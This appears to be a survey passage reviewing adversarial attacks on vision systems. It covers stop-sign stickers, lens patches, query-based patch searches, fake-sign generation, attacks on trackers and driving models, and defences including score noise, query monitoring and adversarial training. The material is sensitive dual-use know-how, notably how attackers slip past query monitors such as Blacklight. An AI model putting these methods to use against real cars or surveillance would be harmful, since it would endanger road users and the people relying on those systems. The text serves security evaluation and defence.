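In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) used white-box access to Faster R-CNN to design three altered stop signs, changing only the red area so that people could still read the lettering. In a car park, they set up each one beside a real stop sign as a control and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (60 metres) at 5 to 15 miles an hour. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame but recognised the altered signs as stop signs in only one frame out of 1,217. It identified the sign designed to look like a person as a person in 190 of that sign's 405 frames, and in nearly all the others it detected nothing there.

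The signs did not fool the detector at steep angles. In indoor photographs taken from 5 feet away and 60 degrees to the side, it recognised all three as stop signs. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated the distortion caused by such angles.

Most of the transfer tests also failed. The *ShapeShifter* study tested seven other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of each sign, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. Six of the seven found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign designed to cause any error, and the seventh found one in 12 of them. The "person" sign transferred better, with three detectors finding a stop sign in no more than four of its 15 photographs.

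The two studies used very different thresholds, which may explain why they seem to disagree about transfer. In *ShapeShifter*, any stop sign detection with a score of at least 0.30 counted as a failed attack. A sign detected with a score of 0.50 would therefore count as a failed attack there but a successful one in the Faster R-CNN tests of Eykholt and colleagues. Both studies are good evidence that a white-box attack can survive printing, but the evidence that such a sign also fools a detector the attacker has never accessed is much weaker.

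### A patch on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera can alter the lens instead of the object. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021) printed eight blurry coloured ovals on transparent film and stuck the film to the lens. They adjusted the position, size, shape and colour of each oval to hide stop signs, while penalising any change in the scores of other objects. The penalty matters because a camera that missed everything would soon attract attention.

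The ovals were computed with white-box access to YOLOv5, and the transfer tests were digital. Average precision for stop signs fell from 95.2 to 52.7 per cent on YOLOv5, from 81.5 to 57.4 on YOLOv2 and from 94.3 to 54.5 on Faster R-CNN.

Zolfi and colleagues tested the printed film by putting it on a webcam's lens and pointing the webcam at a computer screen that showed driving videos. YOLOv5, the only detector in this test, missed 42.3 per cent of stop signs. It missed 20.6 per cent when the film had randomly placed and coloured ovals, so about half of the effect came from just having blobs on the lens. In most scenes the detector eventually found the sign, but very late.

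Plain red film, which requires no model or optimisation, hid a stop sign from a Tesla's driver-assistance system. But it also made YOLOv5 miss 83 per cent of the other objects.

### Making one substitute behave like several

A physical attacker who cannot query the target would ideally compute the patch on many substitute models at once, but suitable models can be hard to find and slow to run. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, try to get the same benefit from a single model. They treat the patch like a model in training, which does well on familiar examples and badly on new ones if it has learned too many of their details. Three kinds of random variation are meant to prevent this:

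- **The photographs** vary slightly in size, framing, colour and rotation, so the patch can't depend on particular images.
- **The substitute model** changes a little at each step. Many networks are built from blocks that take an input z and output z + F(z), where F(z) is the block's own contribution. T-SEA sometimes multiplies F(z) by a random number near 1, which gives a slightly different model each time.
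- **The patch** has a random square blanked out in some steps, so the attack can't rely on one small part of the pattern.

Huang and colleagues tested the patches digitally on eight detectors. The table gives the average mAP, in per cent, of the seven detectors other than the substitute. AdvPatch is the older method they started from.

| Substitute | AdvPatch | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.5 | 9.2 |
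| YOLOv3 | 57.2 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.8 | 47.9 |

T-SEA strengthened the attack with every substitute model in the table, but the choice of substitute mattered at least as much. The old method with YOLOv2 as the substitute did more damage than T-SEA with YOLOv3. Random variations of a single model may not make up for a poor choice of substitute.

The 9.2 per cent figure also depends on the test. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average mAP of 31.6 per cent when T-SEA was run with the same substitute against the same seven detectors on INRIA, a set of everyday photographs of people.

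### Searching for a patch with queries

An attacker who can query the target, perhaps by buying the same product, can design a patch without a substitute detector. The difficulty is the number of colour values to search. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) reduces the search with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The paper's attack, BBNP, searches over about 120 of these numbers, compared with 196,608 colour values for a patch of 256 by 256 pixels.

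The attacker starts from a list z and makes n copies, each shifted in a random direction εₖ by an amount σ. The GAN turns every copy into a patch. The attacker pastes each patch onto people in a set of photographs, queries the detector, and computes a loss Lₖ, which is high if the detector still finds the people confidently. The direction in which the loss rises is then roughly

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n}L_k\,\varepsilon_k$$

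because directions that produced a high loss get a large weight in the sum. The attacker moves z the opposite way and repeats. Further terms favour smooth patches that look like a recognisable kind of object. The method needs confidence scores, but no gradients from the detector.

Lapid and colleagues tested five detectors on INRIA photographs, with a patch that covered a quarter of each person's bounding box. All the tests were digital, although the preprint's full title calls the attacks "physical". The table shows average precision for people, in per cent. For BBNP, it gives the best of eight runs with different settings. The white-box attack also searches the images a GAN can generate, but it uses the detector's gradients to guide the search.

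| Detector | No attack | Square Attack | BBNP | White-box GAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 43.9 | 23.2 | 16.9 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 61.6 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 61.7 | 28.6 | 36.1 |
| SSD | 72.4 | 62.8 | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 86.3 | 57.3 | 86.6 |

L-DETR, the only transformer-based detector tested, resisted the attacks best. But the white-box patch was far less effective against it than BBNP was, which is odd because a white-box attack has more information about the detector. Lapid and colleagues ran the white-box attacks with their published default settings, which may not suit a transformer.

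BBNP patches also worked to some extent on detectors that the attacker had not queried. The patch made on Tiny-YOLOv3 left YOLOv5s with an average precision of 36.0 per cent and L-DETR with 77.7 per cent. In a survey of 40 people, BBNP patches scored 72 out of 100 for looking natural, compared with 60 for the white-box GAN patches and 15 for an older, abstract kind. The survey used only three patches of each kind, so the gap between 72 and 60 is weak evidence that BBNP patches look more natural than the GAN patches.

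The main obstacle is the number of queries. Lapid and colleagues give a budget of 110,000, which is 110 candidate patches multiplied by 1,000 rounds. The method averages each candidate's loss over a set of photographs, so the number of images submitted may be higher. At the Google price of $2.25 per 1,000 images used earlier, the search would cost about $250 if each candidate needs one image and about $25,000 if each needs 100. An attacker who owns a copy of the product pays nothing per query, but still has to extract confidence scores from it.

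### When a lower mAP hides nobody

Cao and colleagues argue that mAP exaggerates the effect of patches on a driving system. A patch on a pedestrian's chest may split one good box into two, one around the head and one around the legs. If neither box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, mAP counts a missed pedestrian and two false detections. The detector has still reported a person in the right place, and Cao and colleagues assume a car would still slow down.

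The paper proposes the practical attack success rate (PASR). The attacker puts the patch on every person in an image, and the attack succeeds if at least one of them no longer overlaps any reported box. The table shows the digital results for patches computed on YOLOv2, averaged over eight sets of images. P³A is the paper's own attack, which lowers the product of a box's score and its IoU with the largest person in the image. Each cell gives PASR and then mAP, in per cent, so a strong attack has a high PASR and a low mAP.

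| Target | Random patch | T-SEA | P³A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 17.0 / 87.6 | 36.2 / 32.2 | 50.2 / 16.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.8 / 81.5 | 51.0 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 25.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2 / 86.8 | 23.2 / 67.2 | 31.2 / 55.1 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.1 / 80.3 | 44.1 / 45.0 | 50.5 / 30.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1 / 83.2 | 31.7 / 64.0 | 35.7 / 56.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1 / 82.5 | 26.0 / 53.4 | 47.5 / 27.0 |
| SSD | 18.2 / 84.0 | 35.2 / 57.3 | 49.5 / 35.6 |

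The Faster R-CNN row supports their complaint about mAP. T-SEA cut mAP by 29 percentage points more than a random patch did, but completely hid someone in only 3 per cent more of the images.

They also tested three newer detectors, again digitally. Patches from YOLOv2 had a PASR of 42.2 per cent on RT-DETRv2, 37.8 per cent on YOLOv8 and 45.1 per cent on YOLO11. The results are useful because they cover a transformer and fairly recent YOLO models, but there are no random-patch figures to compare them with.

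Cao and colleagues claim a PASR of "up to 52%" for transfer between models, but 52 per cent is the average over all 56 pairs of different models among the eight older detectors. Individual pairs range from 31 to 86 per cent.

PASR can overstate a patch's effect because it counts a whole image as a success if the detector misses just one person. If ten pedestrians wear the patch and only a distant one goes undetected, the image still counts. This helps explain why even a random patch succeeds on about a fifth of images. PASR can also undercount successes, because a hidden pedestrian doesn't count if the box of a detected neighbour overlaps them.

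### Small pedestrians in large images

Researchers usually compute patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide, while the driving images in this study are 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide. Suppose a pedestrian is 200 pixels tall in both. A detector that resizes images to 640 pixels wide leaves the small photograph almost unchanged but shrinks a 1,920-pixel frame to a third of its width, so the pedestrian becomes 67 pixels tall. A patch 40 pixels tall in that frame shrinks to 13 pixels and loses most of its detail.

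To account for this, P³A places some training photographs on a much larger blank canvas, so that the people take up less of the image. Across the seven sets of driving images, its patches had an average PASR of about 55 per cent on detectors other than the substitute, compared with 46 per cent for T-SEA. Some of that gain must come from P³A's different objective.

The explanation is plausible, but the results don't clearly show that patches from small photographs fail on large ones. T-SEA's patches had a higher PASR on the driving images than on INRIA with all eight substitutes (45.9 per cent against 17.6 for patches made on Faster R-CNN, for example). This may be an artefact of the measure, since driving images contain many small figures that any patch can hide. By mAP, T-SEA did clearly worse on the driving images with YOLOv2 and YOLOv4 as substitutes, but not with most of the others.

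### A road test at 7 kilometres an hour

Cao and colleagues also printed their patch on A4 paper and attached it to the chest of one pedestrian, who stood still and faced the camera. A car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h, with a phone filming from inside. When the pedestrian held blank paper instead, YOLOv4-tiny detected them reliably. With the patch, it failed to detect them for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, from when the car was about 4 metres away until it reached them. Patches from three older methods, including T-SEA, prevented detection for at most 0.4 seconds.

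This is a better test than a count of separate frames, because a long gap in detection is harder for a driving system to compensate for. But the test involved one person, one pose and one road, and the only detector with a reported result dates from 2020. The written account also omits which model was used to compute the printed patch, so the attack may not be black-box.

The distance at which the detector misses the pedestrian also matters. At 7 km/h, the car takes about 8 seconds to cover the first 16 metres. The detector must have reported the pedestrian at least occasionally during that time, because the longest gap in detection came afterwards. Cao and colleagues consider only close range dangerous, but a faster car would have to start braking when it was still well over 4 metres away, where the sheet of paper looks small.

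## When a fooled frame becomes a failed system

The A4 patch that hid a pedestrian for 2.3 seconds fooled a detector running on phone video. The detector was not connected to a car's brakes, so the test could not show whether a car would have stopped. An attack succeeds at the system level only if it changes what the whole product does, for example if a car drives past a stop sign or an alarm fails to sound.

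### Between the detector and the brakes

A driving camera typically takes 20 to 30 frames a second, so a detector that misses a stop sign in one frame can still find it in the next, a fraction of a second later. Most systems also link the frames with a tracker. In the usual design, called tracking-by-detection, the tracker predicts an object's position in the next frame from its recent movement, then matches that prediction to a nearby box from the detector. If no box matches, the tracker keeps the object for a while, typically for up to 3 seconds. Hiding a sign for half a second after the tracker has picked it up therefore achieves nothing. Many trackers also need several matching detections before they accept a new object, which removes false objects that appear in only one frame.

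A planner then decides what the car should do, and a controller works the brakes and steering. Some systems also check the camera's output against a map or another sensor, such as radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). In driver assistance and surveillance, a person may make the final decision.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how much of an attack survives these steps. They printed altered stop signs from three published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then deleted stop sign detections to match those rates, while the tracker, planner and controller worked normally. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, the simulated car never crossed the stop line. At 30 mph it needed about 15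 metres to brake, and one of the altered signs was still detectable in 90.4 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had picked up the sign before the car had to brake.

The strongest attack added only about 5 percentage points to the share of frames in which the detector, YOLOv2, missed the sign, so it is not surprising that the car stopped. Averaged over all nine ranges, that share was 71.2 per cent with the attack and 66.4 per cent with an unaltered sign, which YOLOv2 did not detect beyond 20 metres. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 71.2 per cent, the attack's frame-level success rate, as evidence that fooling a detector may not affect the car. The figure is misleading because it includes frames in which YOLOv2 would have missed the sign without the attack.

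Tracking does not protect against every hiding attack. The same study introduces SysAdv, a hiding attack that accounts for the car's braking distance and how large the sign appears as the car approaches. It raised the rate of stop sign violations by around 70 per cent. However, when the same research group published a later survey, nobody had shown that SysAdv transfers to a model the attacker has not accessed.

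### Thirty attack combinations on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on commercial products in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested the sign recognition in four recent cars, which they call C1 to C4. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers do not reveal which ones. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

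Wang, Xie and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had already hidden printed signs from models other than the substitute: RP2 (the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three from the papers, with advice from the original researchers. In white-box checks, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within 3 percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded more often than the original (84.5 per cent against 60.5).

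The researchers computed the stickers on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put them on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park. They then drove each car past at 5 mph. The three attacks, two models and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

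| Car | Sign | Keeps signs in memory | Attacks that succeeded, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 |

All four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in every run. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. FTE failed on every car, although its paper reports that it fooled a production car.

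However, the original papers generally counted frames, while this study counted whole approaches to a sign, so some drop between the two averages was to be expected. Three runs are also too few to judge any one combination, since an attack that works on half of all approaches would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on production cars.

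Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one car model from each of four brands.

### A memory tied to place

To explain the failures, Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car and showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign long before. The researchers call this spatial memorisation, in which the system stores a sign with its position and clears it only when the car has passed.

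To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect and store it. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose a car has ten such moments as it approaches, and the outcome at each is independent of the others. If a hiding attack works 90 per cent of the time at each moment, and the detector reports a fake sign 10 per cent of the time at each, the chances of success over the whole approach are

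$$P(\text{hiding})=0.9^{10}\approx 0.35,\qquad P(\text{fake sign})=1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

The attack that fools 90 per cent of individual frames succeeds about half as often overall as the one that fools 10 per cent. This result assumes that the ten moments are independent, but they are not fully so, because neighbouring frames share much the same light and angle. If all ten succeeded or failed together, the overall success rates would stay at 90 and 10 per cent, so the true rates probably lie somewhere in between.

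Wang, Xie and colleagues turn this into two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{HA}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^{\,i}_{AA}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here d is the distance from which the detector finds an unaltered sign. Testers divide d into n segments, and fⁱ is the attack's frame-level success rate in segment i. The car's speed is v, and t is the duration of the shortest detection that the system will store, so d/(vt) is the number of moments of length t in the time the car takes to travel d.

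The table shows SysHA applied to stop signs over the last 30 metres. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors, including YOLOv8 and DETR. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | White-box: frames hidden | White-box: SysHA | Transfer: frames hidden | Transfer: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

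A hiding attack can fail because it is weak over a single stretch of road. White-box RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the system would almost certainly store the sign.

RP2 and FTE hid the sign in fewer frames as transfer attacks than as white-box attacks, yet their SysHA scores were higher. The most likely explanation is that the stickers worked throughout the approach on one or two of the six detectors and poorly on the rest. The production cars showed a similar all-or-nothing pattern.

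The scores depend heavily on t, which outsiders do not know. The parking test shows only that 1 second is enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues average over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For white-box RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15 per cent if t is 1 second and 2 per cent if t is half a second.

The formula also uses the share of frames in which the sign is hidden as the chance of hiding it for a whole moment. If a system stores a sign only after detecting it in most frames of that moment, an attack that hides the sign in 60 per cent of frames might prevent storage nearly every time.

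Even so, the system-level metrics show that frame-level rates can rank attacks in the wrong order. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that fakes them. In the white-box tests, the hiding version's frame-level success rate was about three times the faking version's, but its SysHA was only 45.1 per cent, while the faking version's SysAA was 87.6 per cent. As transfer attacks, the hiding version scored 12.4 per cent and the faking version 64.2 per cent on the same metrics.

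### Memory cannot be the whole cause

C1 has no memory, yet it resisted all six attacks, which suggests that memory is not the main obstacle to hiding attacks. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, does have memory, so the two successful stickers must have kept the stop sign hidden for almost the whole approach.

A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the stickers never fooled the cars' detectors. Attacks often transfer poorly between academic models, and a production car's detector may differ from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN more than those two models differ from each other. Memory may still have defeated some attacks on C2, C3 and C4. Four cars are too few to separate the two causes, and Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor". Maps can't explain the failures, since no map would show temporary signs on a car park roof.

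The low speed also gave the cars about six times as many chances to detect and store each sign as they would have on an ordinary road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Hiding attacks might do better at normal speeds, although motion blur could weaken the pattern. All the tests took place in bright afternoon sun, which leaves rain, dusk and headlights untested.

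An earlier attack on one production car succeeded much more often, partly because of how the researchers chose the signs. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, altered speed limit signs to make the car read a different limit. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen to a second classifier, kept roughly 100 that fooled it from more than 90 per cent of viewing positions, and picked a final set by hand for printing. About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

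Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a failure if the car did not react to the sign, although an attacker trying to hide the sign would count that as a success. They counted it as a success if the recognition system froze, as it sometimes did for about a minute. The 40 per cent figure is good evidence that an attacker with time to screen many designs can fool a particular car, but it is not the success rate of a typical altered sign.

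### Fake signs on commercial systems

The tests on C1 to C4 left out fake signs, an attack that the systems' memory should make easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap. Its attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce pictures that look to people like logos or graffiti but that recognition systems report as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

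DiffSign had a 97 per cent success rate on the sign-recognition systems of two production cars, across two sign types and several positions. In a simulation of the whole driving system, it caused unnecessary emergency stops every time, while the older attacks that Ma and colleagues tested caused none. The memory explanation predicts this contrast with the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks. But DiffSign is a newer and quite different attack, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from memory.

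### Attacks on trackers and driving models

Some recent attacks target the tracker, or a model that drives the car directly, instead of a standalone detector. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) argues that perturbations made for common detectors such as YOLO may transfer to tracking-by-detection systems built on those detectors, where they break up real tracks and create false ones.

Newer trackers carry each object forward from frame to frame as a "track query", a learned summary of its appearance and movement, instead of using a separate detection stage. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks on this design. One fills the tracker's fixed number of queries with false objects, and the other corrupts the stored summaries so that they no longer match the real objects.

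In one example, a single attacked frame made a tracker called MeMOTR lose every pedestrian. Although the frames in between were clean, it began to track them again only 15 frames later, about half a second at 30 frames a second. A tracker's memory, which usually smooths over a bad frame, can therefore also prolong the damage. On videos of dense crowds, the corruption attack lowered MeMOTR's overall tracking score from 69.6 to 37.7.

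These are white-box results, and computing the perturbation takes about 3 seconds per frame. Bouzidi and colleagues also tested the blur and coloured stripes that sound waves or electromagnetic interference can cause in a camera, but only in simulation. They present older attacks as ineffective against this kind of tracker, but their own results only partly support this. On the same videos, Daedalus, the attack that floods non-maximum suppression, lowered the score of another tracker, MOTRv2, from 59.6 to 29.3, about as much as their own best attack, which lowered it to 29.6.

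End-to-end driving models turn camera images into a planned path without a separate list of objects. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some of the frames significantly degraded driving in a closed-loop simulation, where each action by the car changed what its camera recorded next.

An attacker can adjust the attack as the victim car responds. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of their own vehicle. Each pattern on the screen pushes the victim's steering in a particular direction. A rear camera records how the victim responds, and software changes the pattern if the turn is too weak or too strong. The attacker aims to lead the victim to a different destination without a crash. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes for each of two driving models.

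Sun and colleagues call the attacker in these tests "graybox", but the attacker has the victim model's weights, so the attack is white-box in the usual sense. In their black-box test, they computed patterns on one version of a driving model and used them against two other versions, over four routes. One version followed the attacker's whole route every time, and the other followed 79 to 100 per cent of it. All the versions use the same kind of image backbone, so these results are weak evidence that the attack would work on an unfamiliar car. The physical test used a small model car indoors, with a phone as the screen.

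Adding sensors may not prevent such attacks. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers produced matching errors in camera and lidar data, so a system that compared the two would have found no conflict.

### Fixed cameras, drones and single images

A surveillance camera also records a person over many frames, but the alarm rule determines which attacks those frames help to stop. Suppose the detector makes ten independent checks while an intruder is in view. As before, at each check a hiding attack has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the detector has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a fake intruder.

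| Detections needed for an alarm | Hidden intruder raises no alarm | Fake intruder raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 of 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 93% | 7% |

The first row is the same as spatial memorisation. Requiring just three detections shifts the advantage to the attacker, so a deployer who raises the requirement to avoid false alarms also makes hiding much easier. Detections at different moments may also be far from independent. The view from an approaching car changes, but someone who stands still in front of a fixed camera appears at the same distance and angle in every frame, so a patch that works once may keep working.

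A guard watching live video would probably notice an intruder with a large printed pattern. But many guards see only the clips that the software has flagged, and an intruder hidden from the software would not appear in them. A guard reviewing those clips could easily dismiss a fake intruder, so human review protects better against fabrication than against hiding.

Drones that follow a person face a different problem because the tracker's output also moves the camera. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes such a drone fly too close to its target, where it could be captured or crash. The evaluation included closed-loop tests on commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir. The results show that repeated frames do not necessarily protect a drone, since every wrong movement affects the next frame. The attack targets a tracker that follows one chosen object, so a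 plain detector on a drone may not fail in the same way.

A service that checks single uploaded images has no later frames, tracker or memory to correct a mistake. With only one frame, SysHA and SysAA both equal the frame-level success rate. Published success rates for digital attacks therefore apply more directly to these services than to cars, provided the services use detectors similar to those tested and nobody checks the results.

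## Defences and what they do against black-box attackers

A service that checks single uploaded images has no later frames to correct a mistake, so its deployer has to make attacks harder. The deployer can give the attacker less information, but this helps only against attackers who rely on the target's answers. The deployer can also make the model more robust, clean or check incoming images, or add a method that guarantees part of the output against a limited class of attacks.

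### Returning fewer or less accurate scores

Random-search attacks keep a change to the image when it moves a score in the direction the attacker wants, so a deployer can hinder them by returning boxes and labels without scores. GARSDC, the attack by Liang and colleagues that starts from substitute models, needs scores and could not run as published against such an interface. Withholding scores does not reduce the detector's accuracy, but customers can no longer choose their own score threshold.

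Some attacks don't need scores, however. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model gets wrong and reduces the alteration step by step, keeping only versions that the model still gets wrong. Its designers tried it on two commercial models from the company Clarifai. The basic form of BlackCAtt, which attacks detectors, needs only boxes and labels. An attacker can also learn from the box coordinates, as in PRFA.

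Rounding is a weaker version of the same idea. If the interface rounds scores to one decimal place, an attacker cannot see a fall from 0.91 to 0.88, but a fall from 0.86 to 0.84 appears as a drop from 0.9 to 0.8. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) found that rounding did not perform well on image classifiers. It recommends adding a little random noise to the scores instead, and claims that this can stop attacks that are allowed a million queries.

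Later tests of noise were less encouraging. An attacker can send the same image n times and average the answers, which divides the noise by √n, so 100 repeats reduce it to a tenth. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences that alter the scores, including its own Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD). GCD keeps the top label but changes the scores to point the attacker in the wrong direction. It gives the same answer every time, so averaging doesn't help the attacker. The table shows attack success rates on a small image classifier, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The Bandit attack estimates gradients from the scores.

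| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Square Attack | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Noise added to the image | 1.0 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Noise added to the output | 0.6 | 64.1% | 47.7% |
| Random rescaling of the output (RLS) | 0 | 47.3% | 25.1% |
| Misleading score slopes (AAA) | 0.1 | 43.4% | 38.1% |
| GCD | 0 | 30.7% | 28.1% |

GCD slows random search by causing wrong decisions. Let θ be the angle between the true gradient of the attacker's loss and the gradient that the altered scores suggest. For a small step in a random direction, the chance that the scores show an improvement as a setback, or the reverse, is

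$$P(\text{wrong decision})\approx\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

GCD aims to make gradients point in opposing directions, at an angle of more than 90 degrees. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten images, the average angle was only about 25 to 28 degrees. At that angle the attacker makes a wrong decision about 15 per cent of the time, which wastes queries but still lets the attack progress.

Javeri and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to these defences on a transformer classifier. Against GCD, the best adapted attack succeeded on 30.1 per cent of images, while the ordinary Square Attack reached 33.8 per cent on the same model, so the adapted attacks were a weak test of that defence. Against AAA, adaptation raised success from 26.7 to 40.5 per cent.

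GCD's drawback is that it distorts scores. On average, it moved about 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others, slightly more than its stated limit. A customer who uses scores to decide which images need human review would notice the distortion. The study reports no results for any of these defences on detectors, where a defence would also have to disguise the box coordinates.

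### Limiting and monitoring queries

A limit on queries slows down attacks that need many of them. With a limit of 50 uploads a day, GARSDC's average of 2,538 queries would take 51 days. But a successful removal with Square Attack took 274 queries on average against YOLOv11, which would take less than six days. An attacker with several accounts could go faster. A strict limit also shuts out honest customers who have many images to process.

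Query monitoring detects attacks by the pattern of their queries instead of their number. In the usual design, described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the service stores a summary of each query, compares every new query with the stored ones, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This works because an attacker searching for an adversarial image sends long runs of nearly identical images. Blacklight, a well-known monitor, slides a window across the image and turns each stretch of rounded pixel values into a short code, or hash, so two images that differ in only a few places share many hashes. It has reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0 per cent.

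Attackers can adapt to defences that monitor their queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed monitoring the query history and, in the same paper, introduced attacks designed to get past it. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that this first monitor caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which left it open to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Attackers later got past Blacklight's own defence too. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that newer adaptive attacks keep their queries just different enough to stay under a similarity threshold.

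A monitor can still be useful when an attacker knows about it, because avoiding detection restricts how the attacker can search for an adversarial input. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that an attack should count as successful only if it also escapes detection. In its tests, monitors that stored only the last 50 queries remained effective against Square Attack.

False alarms are a particular problem for object detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) warns that monitors based on image similarity may flag stills from a security camera, because successive pictures of an empty corridor are almost identical. If the deployer exempts customers who send video, an attacker can register as one of them.

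None of these measures affects a pure transfer attack, because the first image the deployer receives is the finished adversarial image. A printed patch doesn't use the query interface, and an attacker who owns a copy of the product can query that copy instead.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model itself, so it can help however the attacker prepared the image. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights w that give a low loss on attacked images with their correct answers:

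$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Strict adversarial training recomputes the perturbation δ against the current model as training proceeds. Winter and colleagues appear to have used a simpler form, computing the attacked images beforehand. They took YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO, trained them further on attacked Pascal VOC images, and tested them on separate VOC images. The table gives mAP in per cent, with YOLOv3 first and Faster R-CNN second. The tests used CAA at a setting of 30, EBAD at 50, and OSFD images computed on the same type of detector.

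| Further training on | Clean images | CAA | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 / 79.3 | 6.0 / 3.4 | 18.1 / 24.9 | 6.6 / 3.4 |
| Clean images | 75.8 / 80.4 | 17.1 / 8.0 | 28.1 / 30.2 | 8.3 / 3.6 |
| CAA | 72.2 / 76.9 | 66.3 / 70.3 | 60.6 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 38.0 |
| EBAD | 68.7 / 74.9 | 66.8 / 68.6 | 66.0 / 64.5 | 49.4 / 33.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 / 74.5 | 65.1 / 65.5 | 53.5 / 51.5 | 69.1 / 67.4 |
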